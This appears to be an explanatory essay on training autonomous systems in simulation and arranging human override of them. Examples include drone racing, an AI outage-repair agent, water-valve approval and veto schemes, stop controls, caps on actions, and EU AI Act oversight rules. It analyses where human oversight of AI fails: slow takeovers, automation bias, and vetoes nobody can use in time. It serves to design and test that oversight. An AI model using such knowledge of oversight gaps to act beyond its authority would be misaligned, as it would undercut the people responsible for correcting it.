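In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used this method to train Swift, a small drone with four propellers, to race through a series of gates. In simulation, Swift scored points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in its camera's view.

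A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 0.03 seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h ends up 83 cm from where it should be, more than half the width of a 1.5-metre gate. Kaufmann and colleagues identify two main causes of the gap between simulation and reality: the real drone moves differently from the simulated one, and its sensors give it a less accurate estimate of its position.

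The team narrowed the gap between simulation and reality with data from real flights. Cameras around the room tracked the drone precisely as it flew the course, and the team compared its true position and motion with its sensor readings and the simulator's predictions. They added the errors they found to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Another approach is to vary the simulation. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained a drone's policy on simulated drones with different thrust, drag and motor response, changing many of these properties by up to 50%. A policy that works on all these versions has a good chance of working on the real drone, even if none of them matches it exactly.

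The policy may have to be more cautious to cope with so much variety. The MonoRace team's most reliable version took about 23 seconds to complete two laps and succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights. The fastest took under 17 seconds, but it trained with less variation in some properties. The team also scored the versions differently, so variety explains only part of the difference in speed.

Simulation predicted MonoRace's lap times well, but not how often it would crash. Sharp turns overloaded the motion sensor, and its wildly wrong readings caused both crashes in one version's seven flights. Interference from loose camera cables spoiled between 8% and 75% of the images on ten flights. Knocks and repairs changed the camera's angle, so the team recalculated it by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been.

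### Drone races from 2023 to 2026

Swift, an autonomous racing drone, won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. It lost eight of the other ten because it hit a gate or its opponent, and two because it was slower. The human pilots could sometimes carry on after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to recover. It also relied on the course looking the same as in training.

Swift raced on a course its developers could measure in detail. Without that advantage, drones have been less able to beat champions. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professionals in an arena with tracking equipment but was merely competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

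MonoRace had no such equipment at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers supplied both the drone and the course. It beat three human world champions in a knockout contest and reached about 100 km/h. But the results list no finishing times for the three humans in those heats or for MonoRace in the final, so the races tested who could avoid crashing as well as who was faster. In a separate race between four AI drones, MonoRace hit another drone because it had no way of detecting other drones.

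Developers had also given MonoRace a map of the course and the exact size of the gates. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that no drone had yet flown at champion level by learning to turn camera images directly into actions, with all the computing on board.

A machine can succeed in both simulation and the field but perform worse in the field. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a drone succeeded every time, both in tests that combined real flight dynamics with simulated images and in fully real flights, but its laps were 16% to 23% slower in the latter.

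In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to handle rivals by varying their opponents in simulation. Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the course on average, because they had learned to avoid only their training partners. Drones that trained against a wider mix of opponents completed about 90% in four-drone races. In five real races against a Swiss champion, the team's drone finished every time, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average. However, a tracking system gave the drone its own and its rivals' positions, so it didn't have to deal with unreliable sensors.

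A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in the final of the next Abu Dhabi competition, in January 2026. The institute's team flew the fastest AI lap of the championship, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. But with the final level at 4–4, its drone clipped a gate in the last heat and couldn't recover (Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). Swift's developers had identified the same inability to recover as a weakness in 2023. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, said they train with disturbances, but sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight."

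### What a language model learns from incident reports

A language model may have been trained on thousands of incident reports without ever handling an incident. This second-hand experience has some value, as it does for fire commanders who discuss fires that others fought.

Investigators write reports when they already know what happened, so they can leave out much of what confused people at the time. The crew of Flight 1549 spent part of their three and a half minutes finding out that neither engine would restart, which a reader of the report can know from the start. People also write far more about disasters than about false alarms, so a model that learned from reports might overestimate how often an alarm is real.

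The model also gets no feedback on its own judgement. Its developers can provide some by hiding the end of a report, stopping at each decision and having the model commit to an answer. Like the scenarios for human learners, this can show how often the model's diagnosis is right, but not whether a different action would have worked, because the report describes only what followed from the action people took. Investigators needed a simulator to find out what might have happened if Flight 1549 had turned back.

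Developers now also train many language models by reinforcement learning. An agent might repair faults in a practice computer system, where automatic tests score its repairs. It learns from its own actions, but in simulation, so it may have a transfer gap, as a drone does.

### What each kind of experience provides

Simulation can provide a huge number of rare events. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races, far more than they could have flown. Engineers can also repeat a simulated emergency with one detail changed and find out immediately whether an action worked, while feedback from real emergencies is often much less clear.

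Real incidents involve cues and problems that designers leave out of their models, as the designers of ACAS X left out approaches to parallel runways. People may also behave differently when the consequences are real. A commander at a live-burn exercise knows that no child is inside, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey list risk, uncertainty and moral pressure among the differences between exercises and real incidents.

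Some tests fall between the two. The Alaska drone trials used real fires, but people chose where and when to light them.

### Why 300 incidents without a failure

Suppose a system fails in 1% of emergencies. The chance that it handles one correctly is 0.99, so the chance that it handles *n* in a row correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If a system gets through 299 emergencies without failing, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A quick way to estimate the number needed is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 300 here.

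| To show that the failure rate is below | Incidents needed without a failure | Time needed at two incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | Nearly 3 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 29 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 287 years |

If the system fails once, testers need 473 incidents in total to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. Hundreds of Waymo cars faced dark traffic lights in the San Francisco blackout, but they ran the same software and had the same problem, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of unrelated incidents would.

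It also assumes that future emergencies will be like past ones. Suppose 30 of the 299 incidents were of an unfamiliar kind. If the mixture stays the same, the overall failure rate is still probably below 1%, but 30 successes show only that the failure rate in unfamiliar incidents is below about 10%. A major software update can also make the old record less relevant, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

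Simulation can produce 299 incidents in minutes, but the results apply only to incidents like the simulated ones. Versions of MonoRace succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, yet the version with the overloaded sensor crashed in two of seven real flights.

### From silent trials to limited authority

An online shop could give an AI agent experience in stages before letting it repair outages alone. Engineers would first create thousands of faults in a copy of the shop's systems. These tests would show whether the agent can repair the faults the engineers thought of, and would reveal many of its worst mistakes without harming customers.

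The agent would then go through a silent trial, in which it receives live data from real incidents and records what it would do, but can't act or show anyone its advice during the incident. This tests it on missing logs, misleading alarms and other problems that the copy may not have had. If an engineer reinstalls the old version of a program at 2:20 a.m. and the agent would have done so at 2:11, the shop has evidence that the agent could have shortened the outage by nine minutes.

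At two outages a week, a six-month trial would cover 52 outages. If the agent diagnosed all of them correctly, its error rate would probably be below 6%. The people who judge what caused each outage shouldn't see the agent's answer first, or they may be too ready to agree with it. The trial should also cover quiet nights, so the shop can count how often the agent would have repaired something that wasn't broken.

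When the agent and the engineer choose different repairs, a silent trial shows only how the engineer's repair turned out. Engineers can try the agent's repair in the copy, though the copy may not behave exactly like the real shop. A silent trial also can't show how people will respond to the agent. In the Copenhagen trial, the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts made little difference.

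The shop could next give the agent limited authority. It might let the agent reinstall old versions of one program, but only when an engineer is on duty and can undo the change. The shop would then learn whether the agent's repairs work and whether they cause new problems. If the first 29 repairs all succeed, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 10% fail. That failure rate may be low enough for a change that people can quickly reverse, but not for deleting data.

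A fault that occurs once in ten years probably won't come up during the silent trial or the period of limited authority. Even if the agent had repaired many ordinary outages, the shop's only evidence about how it would handle that fault would come from simulation.

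## How human override can be arranged

A shop that has tested its repair agent on a rare fault only in simulation will want a person who can step in when that fault really happens. Whether the person can help depends on how much time is left and what people can do in that time. Researchers have studied this closely in cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over.

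### How long drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated vehicles. One earlier analysis it discusses covered 520 cases from the research literature. Average takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another analysis covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

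These times end with the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. A driver can do that without understanding what is wrong. In an experiment cited in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), drivers who had six seconds to take over noticed 49% of the hazards around them, and those who had three seconds noticed 29%. A driver who takes back control in the average time may therefore be unaware of most of the hazards.

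*Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) points out that early recommendations of three to five seconds came from expert drivers who were just waiting to take over. It proposes that the car tell the driver where the important objects are and what they are doing. This has some support from experiments in which spoken guidance towards the relevant parts of the scene improved drivers' awareness.

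An average is also a poor basis for a time limit, because some drivers take much longer than most. In one study, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But if everyone gets a very long warning, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation, then add a margin. Such predictions need data from experiments like the one in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), where each driver took control nine times in a simulator, in three densities of traffic and during three versions of a memory task. The request always came seven seconds before a collision.

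The worst case is when an automated driving system fails without issuing a request for the driver to take over. Few drivers then avoid trouble, and in one experiment even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lane.

Drivers have big advantages over most people who supervise machines, because they are already at the controls, facing the hazard, and most have driven for years. An engineer who wakes to an alert at 2 a.m. has to find out what the system was doing before she can judge whether it is going wrong, so she realistically needs minutes rather than seconds.

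### How automation takes away practice

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest work and less practice at it. It also leaves them to watch the machine, and even a motivated person struggles to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge argues that a person who has to take control when something goes wrong may lack three things. Their manual skill has declined, so they overcorrect where a practised operator would make one small adjustment. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves is harder to recall, because people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. They also don't know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves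 no time for that.

A lack of manual skill can take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and their successors never have. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

In the earlier example, a company has 100 outages a year, and each repair takes an engineer an hour or an AI agent ten minutes. If five engineers share the work, each handles 20 outages a year. Once the agent repairs 90, each engineer handles only two, both of them hard. The company could leave 20 easy outages to its engineers for practice. That would add 20 × 50 = 1,000 minutes of downtime a year, which is a lot for practice but much less than the agent saves. Drills could replace some of this practice.

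### Checking a machine against the clock

Someone who only approves or rejects a machine's decision needs less skill than someone who has to take over, but can still make the result worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

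| Time to look at the photographs | Correct final answers | Answers changed after seeing the system's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to about 79%, and it helped most when they had the least time. But the system alone would have been right 92.3% of the time, so giving people the final say lowered accuracy.

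By a rough calculation from the published figures, participants were only slightly more likely to switch to the system's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. They switched about half the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and about 40% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. People with less time didn't accept significantly more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

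The participants were members of the public doing a hard task, and the photographs had disappeared by the time the advice came. A trained officer who could look again would probably do better, but many supervisors of emergency systems will also get only a quick look.

The way the software presents its advice may matter. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes another experiment, in which one group saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. Participants in this group who had been right gave in to wrong advice 16% of the time, and those who had been wrong accepted correct advice 59% of the time. That gap is much wider than in the study by Hua and colleagues, though the tasks differed. The group's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who got the advice in other ways, so this method looks promising for reducing automation bias but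 is not proven to improve decisions.

A test of human oversight should include cases where the machine is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their judgements. The researchers argue that organisations should test the people and the algorithm together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions, because a test with only good predictions doesn't reveal how much harm a mistake would do.

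### When people know that the AI has authority

In crises, people may also behave differently when an AI system can act without them. Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, an AI that gave advice, or an AI with authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, participants with the advisory AI behaved much as people traditionally do in a crisis. Those whose AI was in charge of several aspects of the response hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. In a separate crisis simulation, Whyte (2025) also found that American national security officials were wary and reluctant to be assertive.

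When a system is unfamiliar, people have good reason to want more information before they decide. But getting it takes time, and if the AI acts unless somebody objects, a person who pauses to ask for more intelligence has in effect agreed. Whyte doubts that familiarity with the technology will be enough to stop people hesitating, because they are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible. An organisation can at least decide beforehand who is in command.

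*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (2026) proposes Relative Advantage Theory, a general explanation of how people make decisions when they work with AI in an emergency. The paper offers initial evidence consistent with the theory's core assumptions, but the same evidence may also fit rival theories. Even a correct theory of how people decide when to rely on an AI system wouldn't establish when they should.

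### Approval

Suppose an AI system at a water company detects possible contamination one night and proposes to close a main valve. Dirty water would reach the first homes in ten minutes, and the valve takes a minute to close, so the operator has nine minutes to approve. The company has to plan for slow answers, even if the operator answers within two minutes half the time. If one answer in ten takes more than nine minutes, the company will fail to stop one real contamination in ten in time.

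Approval also depends on the operator's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals respond to real contamination, that a needless closure does 10 units of harm, and that letting contaminated water through does 100. Suppose also that the operator rejects 60% of the needless closures and mistakenly rejects 15% of the necessary ones.

- Without approval, 70 needless closures do 700 units of harm.
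- With approval, 28 needless closures do 280 units, and 4.5 missed contaminations do 450, for a total of 730.

Requiring approval makes things slightly worse here, even before counting the late answers. If the operator could also check a separate sensor and wrongly rejected only 5% of the necessary closures, the total would fall to 430. Giving the operator independent information matters more than the approval step itself.

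Approval requests can also pile up, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the San Francisco blackout. Requiring approval therefore works best for rare, separate decisions that can wait for the slowest likely answer.

### A veto with a deadline

The water company could instead have the system announce that it will close the valve in nine minutes unless the operator objects. Like the fighters' ground collision system, it would act at the last safe moment, which gives the operator as much time as possible to step in. This works only if the ten-minute estimate is right. If the water is moving faster than usual, the deadline has to be shorter.

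The designers have to decide what happens if nobody answers. With the same figures, closing the valve has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7 units and leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the system should close it. But if the valve supplied a hospital whose dialysis machines need a constant flow, a needless closure might do 80 units of harm. Closing it would then have an expected loss of 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the system should leave it open and try to reach somebody else.

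An operator's silence is hard to interpret. The operator may agree, be asleep, or never have received the message because the network is down. A button that means "I've seen this and I'm checking" distinguishes some of these cases. When a watch detects a hard fall and the wearer doesn't respond, the silence is evidence of an injury, but silence is rarely that informative in other emergencies.

Designers shouldn't overestimate what a veto can prevent. If the operator answers in time in 90% of cases and recognises 60% of needless closures, the veto stops 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them. A company that would not accept the system acting alone should ask whether stopping about half of its needless closures is enough.

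### A stop control

A stop button is useful only if stopping is safe. A factory robot can usually freeze where it is, but a robotaxi that freezes may block an ambulance, and an aircraft can't stop at all. Stopping halfway through a coordinated manoeuvre can be worse than never starting it, as the mid-air collision over Überlingen showed when pilots received conflicting instructions. Designers need to decide, for each stage of an action, whether the system should freeze, finish or go back.

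The button also has to work when the software fails. At the water company, it should cut the software's connection to the valves, so that stopping the software doesn't depend on it responding to a command. Staff should then be able to work the valves by hand.

People sometimes override an automatic system that is acting correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators, misled by an instrument that suggested there was too much water, cut back the flow within minutes, and part of the core melted. Removing every means of stopping such a pump would be reckless, because it may start when it isn't needed. But designers could require a second person to agree before the pump is stopped, or give operators a separate measurement to check whether it is needed.

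### Authority for acts that people can undo

The company might let the system act alone only when staff can reverse the result. Closing a valve is only partly reversible. Anyone with access can open it again, but customers will already have gone hours without water, and low pressure in the pipes can draw in dirty groundwater through cracks.

The harm from a needless closure grows until somebody notices. The 10 units might represent 2 units an hour for five hours. If the valve closes at the start of a long weekend and nobody checks for 60 hours, the harm is 120 units. With a 70% chance that the closure is needless, the expected loss from closing the valve rises from 7 units to 84, more than the 30 from leaving it open.

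Reopening the valve is also an action, and it could release contaminated water. It would be safer for the system to keep calling people until one of them confirms what to do than to reopen the valve automatically after a time limit. This kind of authority suits actions whose effects somebody will see quickly and that staff have practised reversing.

### Authority agreed in advance

People can also make the decision before the emergency. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) points out that meaningful control depends on who decides, when they decide and how long they have. It recommends prepared "plays", like those in a sports team's playbook, and work agreements that set out how much the machine may do and what it must report as conditions change.

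A response plan for the water company might allow the system to close one particular valve when two different kinds of sensor detect contamination at the same reservoir, and require it to alert the hospital immediately. Engineers, doctors and managers could spend a month debating the plan in advance, instead of having to settle it in nine minutes during an emergency.

This arrangement can fail when a situation meets the written conditions but isn't the one people had in mind. The British Tornado in 2003 matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an incoming missile. At the water company, a crew flushing the pipes might set off both sensors. Permission can also last longer than intended, as when someone turns on automatic closure for a flood and forgets to turn it off. Each agreement therefore needs an expiry date and someone responsible for it, and staff should rehearse it with cases that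 almost meet the conditions.

Neerincx and colleagues based their guidelines on published research and two expert workshops, but didn't test the guidelines. One study they cite found that adjusting the division of work to the urgency and complexity of each task made a real command centre significantly more efficient. This suggests that teams can work this way, though greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean greater safety.

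### Handing over when a case is new

It seems sensible for the machine to handle familiar emergencies and pass new ones to people, but it can confuse the two. Suppose a water company has 100 alarms a year, 10 of them of a new kind. The system correctly flags 8 of those 10 as new, but also flags 9 of the 90 familiar ones. People then receive 17 cases, more than half of them familiar, and the machine acts alone on the two new cases it mistook for familiar ones.

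The eight cases the AI correctly hands over are likely to be the hardest of the year, and they go to people who get little practice. This arrangement works only if the person knows something useful about the new case and has time to learn the rest. Otherwise, the person is no better prepared to handle it than the AI.

The system can help by handing over control early and explaining what doesn't fit, such as a rise in acidity at a reservoir where the other readings are normal. A vague warning may not be enough. In one driving experiment, a warning to watch for hazards did not work as well as an explicit request to take over. Until a person accepts control, the system should keep doing something reasonably safe, such as reducing the flow.

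### A cap on actions

A cap is the only one of these arrangements that limits the damage when every copy of a system makes the same mistake. Suppose the company's software controls 200 valves and a faulty update makes all its sensors report contamination. With a cap of three closures an hour, three districts would lose their water before staff could intervene, instead of as many as 200.

A cap applies equally to a faulty update and a real disaster. If contamination at a treatment works threatens 40 districts, the cap leaves 37 of them unprotected in the first hour. Staff therefore need a quick way to raise the cap, and the system could have permission to exceed it if a laboratory or a separately run sensor network confirms the problem.

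Where an AI acts may matter more than how many actions it takes. Closing two valves on opposite sides of a city may do little harm, but closing the only two that supply a hospital could be disastrous. A useful cap would limit such combinations as well as the total number of actions.

Many organisations combine several of these arrangements, but the same person often has to operate all of them. On a bad night, the water company's operator may need to approve one closure, watch a countdown on another and take over a third case that the system doesn't recognise. If each takes four minutes, she can't do all three in nine minutes. The company should test the arrangements together, with the number of staff who would be on duty.

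### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers deal with this problem by assuming that operators need plenty of time. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to its inspectors, calls for engineered safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the plant first indicates that it needs protective action. During that time, the systems should not depend on an operator to start, adjust or switch off their protective action.

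Operators may still act sooner, and the guidance also considers what they may do during that time, but a designer can't normally make the plant's safety depend on their doing so. The wording about adjusting and switching off systems matters too, because a system that has to be turned down by hand at the right moment needs a quick and correct operator just as much as one that has to be turned on.

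The half hour is a cautious design allowance, not a measurement of how fast people can respond. It makes sense partly because an unnecessary shutdown usually costs far less than a damaged reactor. It also requires automatic equipment good enough to protect the plant alone, so the guidance is a poor precedent for letting an untested AI system act alone just because people are slow. If an organisation can't rely on either the operator or the machine for the first half hour, it may need to change the process so that faults develop more slowly.

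### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make sure that people can effectively oversee them. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
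- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border control are exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

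These requirements don't apply yet. The amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the text of Article 14.

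Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, prioritise ambulances or triage emergency patients, so the earlier date would apply to software like Copenhagen's. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves the regulation of cars and aircraft mostly to separate safety laws.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A system that acts within a second could probably comply if people can monitor it, switch it off and reverse what it does, but no court has ruled on this. Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

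*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check that a system meets these requirements. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but to find out whether people can use it, someone has to give trained staff a realistic alarm, plant a mistake and time them. The requirement about automation bias is even harder to check with a form. Participants in the study by Hua and colleagues knew exactly how often the system was wrong and still abandoned many correct answers.

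### Responsibility for a veto that nobody could use

When an automated system does harm, the person who could have stopped it is an obvious target for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A human supervisor may protect a company or its technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

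A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how difficult these cases can be. An Uber test car driving itself at night hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. American safety investigators found that the car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had failed to predict her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, which was too late for anyone to respond. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their known tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

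People who think the supervisor should be responsible can point out that she accepted a job that was mostly watching, and that supervisors may become careless if they know they won't face consequences. An officer who switches on an automatic weapon also makes a real choice, even if he has no time to stop a particular shot.

Critics of blaming the supervisor argue that blame is fair only if the person had a real chance to act differently. Blaming the supervisor may also be bad for safety. A supervisor can't lengthen a deadline, improve a display or hire more staff, but the company can, and it has less reason to do so if the supervisor takes the blame. The usual reply is that otherwise no one may be held responsible, because dozens of engineers and managers were involved and none of them did anything terrible. The law can partly avoid this by making a producer pay for harm from a defective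 product without anyone having to prove negligence. The EU's 2024 revision of its product liability law applies that principle to software.

It seems fairest to hold each person responsible for the decisions they had time to make. A fighter pilot decides whether to leave the collision-avoidance system on, a commander decides when and where a battery may fire automatically, and a company decides how long its operators have to object. A supervisor is responsible for watching if watching would have revealed the danger, as it probably would have in Tempe, but not for failing to stop something in two seconds.

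Drills can help settle whether an operator who fails to stop an AI's mistake was negligent. If nine out of ten trained operators fail to stop a planted mistake before the deadline, failing isn't negligent, because only an unusually quick operator could succeed. The company would also learn, before any accident, that its human veto doesn't work.
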